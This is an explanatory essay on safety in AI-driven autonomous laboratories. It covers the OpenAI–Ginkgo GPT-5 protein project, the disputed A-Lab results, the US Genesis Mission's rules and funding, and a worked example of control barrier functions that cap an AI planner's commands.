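# Accelerating AI-driven science responsibly: building safety into autonomous laboratories from the start

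## What autonomous laboratories do and how they can cause harm

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose what to do next. Chemists and materials scientists built many of the early ones, for work such as organic synthesis, thin films and catalysts, and biologists now run them too. People still set the goal, stock the supplies and repair the machines, but they take little part in any single run. This makes the work faster, but it also raises safety concerns, because laboratory safety practices developed around people who stand next to their experiments. Governments and companies are paying for more of these laboratories. Whether they can speed up research without more people getting hurt depends a good deal on the safety measures their builders include before the first run.

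### One turn of the cycle

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide an autonomous laboratory into automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the instruments and keeps the data. The work runs in a cycle of design, make, test and analyze. A project that the AI company OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made public in February 2026 is a good example of who does what. It aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria, without having to grow living cells in the reaction.

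GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, wrote the designs as recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 different mixtures, plus controls. Smith, Wong and colleagues explain in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that a validation program then checked the layout, the volumes and the stock of reagents, and rejected designs that the machines could not run. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some always failed.

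Custom code turned each design into a job for Catalyst, Ginkgo's scheduling software, which controlled what the instruments did and in what order. Robot arms and a transport track carried the plates between them. Dispensers filled each well with 20 microliters of liquid, less than a drop, and an incubator kept the plates at 30°C, usually for 20 hours. The test was simple because the chosen protein glows green. An instrument measured the glow, and software converted it into an amount of protein. The figures went back to GPT-5, which analyzed them, recorded its findings in notebook entries and designed the next round.

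Ginkgo's staff prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. After early notebook entries showed that supposedly identical wells differed by more than 40%, the staff also diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solids, and the typical spread fell to 17%.

The software that picks experiments can be simple or elaborate, which matters for safety because it affects how much a person can check beforehand. Fixed automation repeats a fully written procedure, so an expert can review it once. An optimization algorithm chooses the settings within ranges that chemists set. In the most common kind, Bayesian optimization, a statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the outcome of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula called the acquisition function then scores the untried settings, and the one with the best score becomes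 the next experiment. The choice may surprise the chemists, but they can examine the most dangerous combination of settings in those ranges before a campaign (a series of experiments towards one goal under one set of limits) begins.

An agent, by contrast, is an AI model that takes actions through tools, here instruments and robots, and can write a step that nobody listed in advance. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes AutoLabs, an agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that translates a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot but still needs an expert to work with it. Real laboratories mix all of these approaches. For example, Ginkgo's staff wrote every Catalyst protocol and let GPT-5 choose only the mixtures, which gave a very general model roughly the freedom of an optimization algorithm.

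Ginkgo's facility is also a cloud laboratory, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) defines as "an automated wet lab run remotely through software" (a wet lab handles real chemicals and biological materials). Users can submit an experiment from anywhere, see a price, and get data back. Ginkgo opened its service to outside researchers on March 2, 2026, at prices from $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The person who designs an experiment may never meet the people who work in the building where it runs.

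### Two laboratories at work

The headline figures from the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, about 36,000 experiments and a 40% cut in cost, are accurate with qualifications. OpenAI attributes more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates to six rounds of work, but the paper by Smith and colleagues gives those totals for the whole six-month project and reports 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds. The cost of $422 per gram of protein is 40% below the $698 in the best earlier report, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. But the $422 figure comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture than in the robots' plates, and they compared it with Jewett's published number.

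It is harder to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. People picked the problem and set the limits, and between the second and third steps the staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. At about the same time, they gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and Jewett's paper, and the largest jump in performance followed. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his. However, GPT-5 had suggested one of his main savings, a switch to cheaper chemical building blocks, before anyone showed it the paper.

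Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, and the validation program passed both. In one, GPT-5's recipe overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. In the other, GPT-5's code for converting nanoliters to microliters divided by a million instead of a thousand, and every well contained only two sugars. Joy Jiao of OpenAI, apparently describing the first of these plates, told Scientific American that the model had set the amount of water to a negative number, and that the technicians saw the problem but ran the experiment anyway. Smith and colleagues, however, write that the flaws were discovered only afterwards.

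The mistakes put nobody in danger, more because the wells held tiny amounts of fairly harmless material than because of the validation program. The program tested whether the robots could carry out a design, not whether the result would be dangerous. A thousandfold unit error would matter much more in a laboratory that handles explosives or strong poisons.

The other well-known case is the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run to make new inorganic materials, mostly by baking mixed powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a different division of labor from Ginkgo's. One machine learning model, trained on published recipes, proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target material, and another proposed a temperature. Robot arms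 moved the samples through three stations, one for mixing the powders, one for heating them in furnaces, and one for grinding the product and measuring it with X-rays. Other models identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If less than half of it was the target material, an optimization algorithm proposed a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days.

The laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, and it runs overnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work stops. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault.

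Stopping when a fault occurs is reasonable for the A-Lab, because the stable powder in its furnaces just cools. A builder who copies this approach into another kind of chemistry may create a hazard, since some reactions need constant stirring and cooling to stay under control.

### Accidents, misuse and false results

Accidents are the most familiar harm, and preventing them while an experiment runs is called operational safety. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up a process that itself gives off heat, until the cooling cannot keep up. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper from a group of Chinese institutes that proposes a safety architecture for autonomous laboratories, illustrates this with a plan that adds a catalyst all at once, whereas the safe version adds it drop by drop over 30 minutes. The two plans look equally competent as text. Robots can also collide with equipment, software that has lost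 track of a bottle can combine incompatible reagents, and a dropped vessel or a skipped step can release toxic or infectious material.

Some of these accidents start with things that a person would notice at once. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, notes that the laser and force sensors these robots often carry do not detect a stray vial, a contaminated glove or a spill on the floor. A robot may drop a vial and carry on with the next step. The robots' lithium-ion batteries are another hazard because they can explode in a fire. *LabRobFail* (2026), a set of test cases for AI models, sorts the failures of laboratory robots into five groups: failing to find an object, losing grip of it, not completing a movement, doing steps in the wrong order, and breaking a safety rule. Because these are test cases, they do not show how often robots fail.

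Deliberate misuse is a separate problem because it can cause harm even when every machine works as intended. Safety equipment such as a relief valve cannot stop a customer from ordering a dangerous product in innocent-looking pieces. Cloud laboratories make this problem more pressing because the operator may know the user only as an account, and an intruder who steals the account or inserts commands into the connection can also reach the instruments. Preventing such misuse of biological materials is part of biosecurity. The green protein was not dangerous, but the same cycle could be used to improve work that is. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that a model able to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity.

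False results do harm later, when people or software act on them. The best-documented example comes from the A-Lab. The original version of its 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly objected to the quality of the analysis. His group and Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton then published a full critique together, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

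Leeman and colleagues' main point was that two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known materials with disordered structures. Many crystals are disordered, meaning that atoms of different elements share the same positions more or less at random. The databases behind the A-Lab's predictions held only ordered structures, with each element in its own place, so the software could classify an ordered version of a known disordered material as a new compound. Palgrave also told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated reading of the X-ray patterns was at the level of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that a human could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

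*Nature* eventually published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes. They then re-analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 and left four inconclusive. The success count is now 36 of 57, and they removed "novel" from the title.

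Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as a success if it yields the target in either ordered or partly disordered form, but the critics' complaint was that most of the disordered forms were already known. The 36 successes are therefore good evidence that the A-Lab can often make its target materials, but not that it made 36 new ones. The summary line on the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still gives the erroneous figure of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

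In an autonomous laboratory, results usually go first to the software that plans the next experiment. The A-Lab keeps a database of the reactions it has observed and uses it to skip recipes whose outcome it can infer, which can shrink the search by up to 80%. One misidentified product in that database could rule out good recipes without anyone noticing. False results can also cause accidents. *Safe-SDL* recounts a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The instrument identified molecules by mass and could not tell the two apart, so the system continued with the wrong contents in the vessel. The result was a useless mixture, but it could have been worse with other chemicals. The remedy was to add a second instrument that works on a different principle.

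### The public record of accidents

*Safe-SDL* lists four types of incident from working autonomous laboratories: reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, material mix-ups that combined incompatible reagents, and departures from protocol that weakened biological containment. It gives no dates, places, counts or references for these incidents, so readers cannot calculate an incident rate from the list. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a perspective article, describes potential accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures. A brief search of the public record found no documented injury, fire or toxic release in an autonomous laboratory.

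That offers little reassurance, because there are few such laboratories, nobody publishes how many hours they run, and the best-known ones have worked with relatively safe materials. Laboratory accidents also become public mostly when somebody gets hurt. Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, was drawing up tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, when her syringe came apart. She was not wearing a lab coat, and her sweater caught fire. She died eighteen days later. The prosecution that followed put the details on record, including an inspection two months earlier that had found missing lab coats and incomplete training records, according to R&D World. At the University of Hawaii, a static spark ignited a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. That case led to a fine of $115,500, according to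 the University of Houston.

Sangji would probably be alive if a robot had been holding the syringe, which is a serious argument for automating dangerous work. But if the same explosion happened in an empty room, there would be no patient and perhaps no court case, and outsiders might never hear of it unless the laboratory had a system for reporting incidents. A clean public record could therefore mean that autonomous laboratories are very safe, or that they are having small accidents in private.

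### What it means to design safety in

Ordinary laboratory safety depends on a trained person at the bench far more than its written rules show. A chemist who sees a reaction start to foam or change color reaches for the ice bath. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) gives a simpler example, the way a pipette "feels" when something is off. Protocols leave out this knowledge because their writers could assume that readers had it, so a robot that follows a protocol exactly works without it. A student watching through a camera can supply some of it, but cannot smell or touch the experiment or reach it within ten seconds. Even a person at the bench is an imperfect safeguard. Flash Joule heating, a technique for making materials, passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, faster than anyone can react.

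Safety engineers commonly rank protections from most to least dependable, using the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard altogether ranks highest. The A-Lab did something like this when it considered only target materials that should not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water, because its robots handle samples in open air. But Szymanski and colleagues note that using only air-stable ingredients sometimes ruled out the more reactive routes to a target.

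The next option is substitution, such as using a less reactive reagent in place of tert-butyllithium where the chemistry allows. If the hazard has to stay, engineering controls use a physical barrier or device to limit it. An interlock can keep a heater off unless coolant is flowing. A rupture disk on a pressure vessel bursts at a set pressure and lets the gas out safely, whatever the control software is doing. Instructions rank below these controls. For example, a rule might require someone to inspect the vessel after an alarm before the robots restart. Protective equipment, like the lab coat that Sangji was not wearing, comes last.

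The two lowest levels are much less effective in an autonomous laboratory, because there may be nobody to instruct during an overnight run and a lab coat protects only its wearer. They still matter for the staff who load reagents, clear jams and clean up spills, and who may not have seen a hazard develop. But most of the protection has to come from the upper levels. The term "designed in" is best kept for protections of that kind, which are in place before the first run, in the choice of materials, the equipment or the control circuits, and which work even if nobody responds correctly to a hazard.

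By that standard, forbidding a dangerous mixture in an AI model's prompt does not count as designing safety in, because the model may fail to follow the instruction, just as a tired student may. A check that blocks the command is closer to an engineering control, provided the model cannot change the check and the people who wrote it anticipated the right cases. Ginkgo's validation program missed a case, and the team closed the gap only after the overfilled plate had run.

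## The case for building quickly under existing safety rules

Ginkgo's team closed the gap in its validation program after a bad plate got through. People who want to build autonomous laboratories quickly see this as the normal way a new technology becomes safer. They would fund the laboratories now, apply existing laboratory, chemical and workplace rules, and write new rules where experience shows that the old ones fail. The US government's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, comes close to this approach.

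### The cost of waiting

Suppose a drug would save 10,000 people a year, and a laboratory could find it six months sooner by starting now. If the laboratory started later, about 5,000 more people would die. Nobody would investigate those deaths, whereas an explosion in the same laboratory would bring inspectors and perhaps a prosecution. A government that responds only to the harm it can see will therefore tend to be too cautious.

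Canty, Bennett and colleagues (2025) make the scientific part of this case in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*. They argue that problems in energy and medicine now involve more variables than people can search unaided, and that shared autonomous laboratories would let many more researchers work on them.

The drug calculation holds only if experiments are the slow step. A drug candidate still needs years of clinical trials, and if candidates wait a long time for trials, finding one sooner may not help patients much.

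In earlier stages of research, AI may make experiments the slow step. If it helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, a better model makes the backlog of untested ideas longer, while a robot that runs experiments can shorten it. Checking the results may then become the bottleneck. The A-Lab ran experiments quickly, but its critics objected to how its software analyzed the results.

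Robots can also take over dangerous lab work, such as the kind that killed Sheri Sangji. Some experiments involve radiation or toxic chemicals that make it unsafe for anyone to be in the room. Without a robot, these experiments often wouldn't happen, so a rule that delays the robot protects nobody at the bench. The staff who restock and repair the machines still face some of the danger.

### How much faster the laboratories are

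The usual measure is the acceleration factor. Researchers run one search in which an algorithm picks the experiments and a second in which some reference method picks them, and count how many experiments each needs to reach the same target:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method ÷ experiments needed by the algorithm

If random choices take 60 experiments and the algorithm takes 10, the factor is 6. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), collects 33 published values, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The factor tended to be larger for problems with more variables, where random search wastes more effort.

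The median should be read with some care because only seven of the 33 values come from studies that ran both searches as new physical experiments. Most of the others replayed the search on tables of old results, and the rest used simulations. The factor also depends on the choice of target. In one search for tough structures, it was 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of evenly spaced designs, and 56 when the target was the algorithm's own best result.

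More than half of the values use random choice as the reference, and no competent chemist picks experiments at random. Only two values involve human choices, and both are 1.3. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the algorithm needed 10. The other compares people with random search, so it provides little evidence about algorithms.

A harder test, which produced no acceleration factor, compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a problem with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. So the advantage of algorithms over skilled people seems small on simple problems and larger on complicated ones, but few studies have measured it.

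All these figures count experiments rather than time or money, so they omit the months it takes to build and debug a laboratory and the benefit of robots that work through the night. The number of experiments is still a useful measure for safety, because running a hazardous reaction 10 times instead of 60 gives it 50 fewer chances to go wrong. But cheap experiments encourage people to run more of them, and a laboratory that needs a sixth as many experiments per question but investigates ten times as many questions will run more hazardous reactions than before.

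### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The White House's *Executive Order 14363* launched the mission on November 24, 2025. In it, President Trump told the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" on a tight schedule. The platform must connect supercomputers and secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, simulation tools, AI models trained for particular sciences, and agents that explore designs and evaluate results. It must also include tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing.

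| Days after signing | Date | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | Identify the federal computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 240 | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories that can run AI-directed experiments, and the standards they need |
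| 270 | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The order sets demanding security requirements. The platform must meet rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Collaborators outside the government face "uniform and stringent" controls on access to data, and the Secretary must set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users.

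The order does not contain the word "safety." The closest it comes is the 240-day review, because the "technical and operational standards" for robotic laboratories could include safety standards. The Secretary must also report to the President every year on the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships. The report need not cover accidents or near-misses, but including them would be an easy way to start the kind of public record that autonomous laboratories lack.

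A defender of the order can reply that it did not need to mention safety. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, an executive order cannot create new legal authority or funding. This one applies only "consistent with applicable law", so the safety rules that already bound national laboratories stayed in force after Trump signed it, as the build-quickly view recommends.

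The planning documents that followed are harder to defend, because they had room to discuss safety. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has a page on autonomous laboratories that attributes slow discovery to human-driven experiments but doesn't mention safety. The page before it proposes AI agents that would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium and pass only the best options to scientists, cutting development from months to days. The department promises to do this "without sacrificing safety or oversight", but gives no details. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, covers secure access to experimental facilities but not the physical safety of the experiments in them.

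### What the program had built by late 2026

The mission grew quickly. By August 2026 it involved more than 15 agencies and roughly $5 billion in research investment, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. The Department of Energy had launched the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and supercomputers across its laboratories, and the first funding round gave 342 organizations access. In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, bringing the first-year total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Many of the 12 are mainly computing projects on subjects such as fusion and particle physics.

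The think tank IFP, writing before the first project awards in July, counted $320 million in awards for the platform and a further $294 million on offer to project teams. Most of this came from the department's regular budget rather than new funding. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. The dispute matters for the argument about delay because, if the money does come out of other research, the mission slows some discoveries to speed up others.

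The robotics work is much smaller. In May 2026 the department invited its national laboratories to propose testbeds, which are places to develop and test laboratory robots. It planned to spend $30 million, mostly in later years. On October 8 it chose four projects, which the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes:

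- MAESTRO, led by Argonne, will test whether robots' skills improve with use and carry over to other instruments.
- DART, led by Brookhaven, will study when robotic autonomy is reliable, and will compile a "verified failure atlas".
- TRACE, led by Oak Ridge, will connect robots, instruments and agents through standard interfaces, so that other laboratories can reuse the software.
- SPIRE, led by SLAC, will automate work at large X-ray and electron facilities, where some decisions take microseconds and others take hours.

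DART is probably the best evidence for building quickly. A good atlas of robot failures has to be based on robots that fail, and a testbed is a sensible place for those failures to happen. The department also expects the four projects to produce safety practices that other laboratories can adopt.

The terms of the competition put less weight on safety. The Department of Energy's call for proposals, *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), lists safety as one of six areas that a proposal "may address". The description of that area is good, and includes interlocks and fail-safe behavior under realistic hazards. But a team could leave safety out of its proposal, and none of the five judging criteria mentions it. One suggested measure of success is the average time between human interventions. A robot that drops a vial and continues without detecting the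 error would do well on that measure, unless the testbed also checks whether the work was done properly.

Gil said the Department of Energy is already deploying AI agents across its national laboratories and working towards a broader network, Dille reported on December 3, 2026, in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants every experiment it runs to involve some autonomy within five years.

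The US National Science Foundation has also announced a $400 million investment that includes a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which would give more American researchers access to automated experiments. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director at the foundation, said in the announcement that researchers and students would work alongside the automated systems. If he meant in the same room, the argument that robots take people away from danger is weaker for these laboratories.

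*A New National Purpose* (Boakye, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, proposes special zones in Britain to attract investment in automated laboratories and other research infrastructure. Its main recommendations include AI safety as one of several subjects for a new forum of research funders, which would draw on the government's AI Security Institute. A forum can share good practice, but it is a much weaker safeguard than a condition that laboratories must meet before they receive funding.

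### Existing rules and the risk of writing new ones too early

The Department of Energy attaches one firm safety condition to its robotics money. Anyone who works at one of its sites must follow state and federal environmental, safety and health rules, plus the site operator's requirements. Before starting, they must contact the site's facility manager to learn those requirements, and every subcontractor has the same duty. These rules make no exception for robots, so a pressure vessel needs the same protection whether a student or an algorithm chose the pressure.

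Existing safety rules already burden laboratories. Canty and colleagues expect that a large central facility could get hazardous work approved more easily than a small laboratory, but would need more approvals and stricter ones. A small laboratory needs only the approvals for its own work, but may struggle to install the engineering controls they require. More rules for autonomous laboratories could push small groups out without making large facilities safer.

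Supporters of building quickly also worry that detailed rules would lock in immature technology. A regulator who studied the A-Lab in 2023 might have written rules for software that proposes up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. By early 2026, a general language model was designing plates of 78 mixtures at Ginkgo. Those rules would have been useless or needlessly forbidden the work. Standards for robots' interfaces and skills are still in development at the four testbeds.

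This argument is good against detailed rules but weak against general requirements. A rule that a heater must shut off when its coolant stops, regardless of software commands, would have suited laboratories in 2023 and would suit them in 2026. The argument also depends on builders being able to add protections later at a reasonable price, which many safety engineers dispute.

### Whether existing rules cover an agent's choices

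The main objection is that the existing rules deal with other problems. Security rules keep out people who should not have access. Suppose a scientist with full clearance asks an approved agent for a faster synthesis, and the agent adds the catalyst all at once, causing a runaway reaction. Neither better vetting nor better protection against data theft would have prevented the accident.

Ordinary safety rules come closer to covering autonomous laboratories, but a safety officer who approves a written procedure assumes that a trained person will follow it. An AI agent can change the procedure after it is approved, and if this happens overnight, there may be nobody there to stop it.

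In some areas the rules are incomplete. In May 2025 the White House ordered a replacement for the federal policy on risky pathogen research, which it had withdrawn. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that several of the updates in that order were still unfinished. They also warned that private and academic platforms outside federal systems may escape such oversight. This gap is growing as companies raise significant capital for autonomous laboratories. IFP lists Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI among them. Workplace safety law still protects these companies' employees, but it does not specify which biological experiments are too dangerous to run.

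Supporters of building quickly argue that laboratories already require internal approval for hazardous work, and that the reviewers know their own equipment far better than a distant regulator does. Those reviewers can also ask what an AI agent might do, and they don't need to review every experiment. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, too many for a committee to review individually, but a committee could approve the whole campaign once by checking the ingredients, the highest temperature and the largest quantity.

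The strength of this reply depends on how much freedom the software has. If it only chooses settings or mixtures within limits that people have set, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, a safety officer can check the most dangerous combination in advance, and the case for building now under existing rules is strong. The case is much weaker for an agent that writes its own steps, because a safety committee cannot review them before they are written. The committee could still approve the agent's work if it knew that the equipment would reject any command outside set limits.

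## The case for limits enforced by the laboratory's control system

Some engineers want autonomous laboratories to rely for protection mainly on equipment that rejects any command outside set limits. They expect an AI planner to make mistakes however good it becomes, so they want the software and circuits between the planner and the machines to stop those mistakes from hurting anyone.

OpenAI and Ginkgo tested about 36,000 mixtures. In a project of that size, a planner that proposed something dangerous only once in 10,000 experiments would do so three or four times. If the control system checked every proposal and missed one dangerous proposal in 100, something dangerous would get through once in a million experiments, provided the planner and the check failed independently.

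In practice, the planner and the control system's checks may not fail independently. If nobody has studied a new reaction, the planner and the engineer who wrote the check are likely to miss the same hazard. So the case for enforced limits depends on how well people can write those limits in advance.

Enforced limits are useful even without AI. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, uses safety rules to catch inexperienced researchers' mistakes, such as a wrong target position that would drive a robot arm into an expensive instrument. *Safe-SDL*, from February 2026, develops the idea much further for AI planners. It treats their errors as something laboratories will always have to design around, even as models improve.

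### Writing the limits down

*Safe-SDL* starts from what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that a command can be well formed, so that the software can run it, and still be dangerous. For example, "Set the feed pump to 5 mL per minute" has a valid device, number and unit. Whether it is safe depends on the vessel's temperature and contents and on whether the coolant is flowing, and the command includes none of that information.

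To close the gap, people first have to define the conditions under which the laboratory may run by itself. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. A carmaker might restrict a car to motorways in dry weather, for example. *Safe-SDL* turns the conditions into inequalities that software can test. Let x stand for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Each condition becomes a function of x, and the laboratory is inside its domain when

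c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every condition i

One limit in the paper keeps the pressure in a vessel below 80% of its bursting pressure. For a vessel that bursts at 10 bar, the function is c(x) = P − 8, which equals −3 at a safe 5 bar and +1 at an unsafe 9 bar. Other limits cap the oxygen in a furnace at 50 parts per million, restrict a biology laboratory to organisms of low or moderate risk, and cap the total energy that the stored chemicals could release. Some conditions are yes-or-no tests, such as whether two chemicals may touch.

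People can look up the answers for common solvents and acids. A newly made compound has no entry in the table, so the laboratory must either refuse to use it or rely on a guess. If it always refuses, it can work only with chemistry that people already understand, which defeats much of the purpose of a laboratory built for discovery. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that fixed limits restrict exploration. It leaves to future research the problem of widening them safely as data come in.

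### How a barrier function changes a command

The inequalities show whether the laboratory is safe now, but not whether it is about to become unsafe. A reactor at 79°C is below its 80°C limit, but if it is heating by 10°C a minute, it will reach that limit in six seconds. A control barrier function deals with this by restricting how fast the equipment may approach a limit.

The engineer chooses a function h(x) of the equipment's state x that is positive when the equipment is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is all the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For a reactor, h can be the maximum allowed temperature minus the current temperature. For a robot arm, it can be the squared distance to an obstacle minus the squared minimum allowed distance. If there are several limits, the state must satisfy all of them.

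The engineer also needs a model of how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the command, g(x) describes its effect, and f(x) covers everything that happens without it, such as heat escaping to the room. The barrier condition in *Safe-SDL* is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to dh/dt, the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The usual choice is γh, where γ is a positive constant. With that choice, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −γh. The safety margin can shrink, but the maximum rate allowed falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the limit. Equipment that starts in the safe set and obeys the condition therefore stays there.

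Many commands may meet the condition. The controller picks the one closest to what the AI planner requested, u_AI:

u* = the permitted u that makes ‖u − u_AI‖² smallest

If the request already meets the condition, the controller passes it on unchanged.

Take an invented reactor with a pump that feeds in a reagent. The temperature T is in °C, time is in minutes, and the feed rate u is in mL per minute:

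dT/dt = 2u − 0.05(T − 20)

Each milliliter warms the mixture by 2°C as it reacts, and the mixture loses heat to a room at 20°C. The limit is 80°C and γ is 0.1 per minute. With h = 80 − T, the barrier condition is

2u − 0.05(T − 20) ≤ 0.1(80 − T)

At 70°C the mixture loses 2.5°C a minute to the room, and the condition lets it warm by at most 1°C a minute. So 2u can be at most 3.5, and the highest permitted feed is 1.75 mL per minute. If an agent requests 5 mL per minute, the pump delivers 1.75, but a request for 1 is delivered in full.

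| Temperature | Heat loss per minute | Permitted rise per minute | Highest feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0°C | 6°C | 3.00 mL/min |
| 50°C | 1.5°C | 3°C | 2.25 mL/min |
| 70°C | 2.5°C | 1°C | 1.75 mL/min |
| 80°C | 3°C | 0°C | 1.50 mL/min |

At the limit, a feed of 1.5 mL per minute replaces exactly the heat that escapes. Without the barrier, a feed of 5 mL per minute would heat the reactor from 70°C to 80°C in less than 90 seconds.

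The controller has to keep repeating this calculation. A feed of 1.75 is acceptable at 70°C, but if the pump held that rate, the mixture would pass 80°C after about 14 minutes and eventually settle near 90°C. If the controller constantly recalculated the rate, the mixture would be at about 77.5°C after 14 minutes and still rising, but more and more slowly. The appendix to *Safe-SDL* describes its temperature condition as moving the reactor away from the limit, but the condition allows the temperature to approach the limit gradually.

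The value of γ determines how early the controller intervenes. If γ were 1 instead of 0.1, the controller would allow the requested 5 mL per minute at 70°C but still cap the flow at 1.5 mL per minute at 80°C. The reactor could work faster, but the thermometer and pump would have to respond much more quickly near the limit.

Changing a command also changes the experiment. If the database records a feed of 5 when the pump delivered 1.75, the planning software will draw the wrong conclusion from the result. The controller picks the numerically closest permitted command, which may not be the one a chemist would choose, because a slower feed can give a different product. If the controller adjusts a pump and a stirrer together, "closest" also depends on how an engineer weighs a change of 1 mL per minute against one revolution per minute. For some experiments it would be better to stop and report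 the reason to the planning software than to run an altered version.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The reactor equation assumes that each milliliter reacts as soon as it arrives. Suppose instead that the reaction is slow to start, and 10 mL of unreacted reagent collects in the vessel while the thermometer reads 70°C. The barrier function depends only on temperature, so the controller still allows 1.75 mL per minute. When the reaction starts, the 10 mL can heat the mixture by 20°C, at 2°C per milliliter, to 90°C, even if the pump has already stopped.

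That figure leaves out cooling. With the equation's heat loss included, the mixture still passes 80°C if the 10 mL reacts at a steady rate within about three and a half minutes. If the reaction takes longer, enough heat escapes to keep the mixture below the limit.

The controller in this example calculates correctly, but its guarantee holds only if the equation describes the reactor, the sensors read correctly and the available commands can always prevent the danger. *Safe-SDL* itself states the last assumption, that the commands must have enough influence over the variables that matter for safety. They may not, for example, when the controller can close a valve but cannot remove reagent already in the vessel.

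An engineer who thought of this hazard could include it. If a is the amount of unreacted reagent in milliliters, a better barrier function is h = 80 − T − 2a, which allows at most 5 mL of unreacted reagent at 70°C. A thermometer cannot measure a, so the laboratory would have to estimate it from the heat released so far or take samples. Somebody would also have to think of each other hazard, such as a stirrer that has stopped or a by-product that decomposes at 75°C, put it in the model and find a way to measure it.

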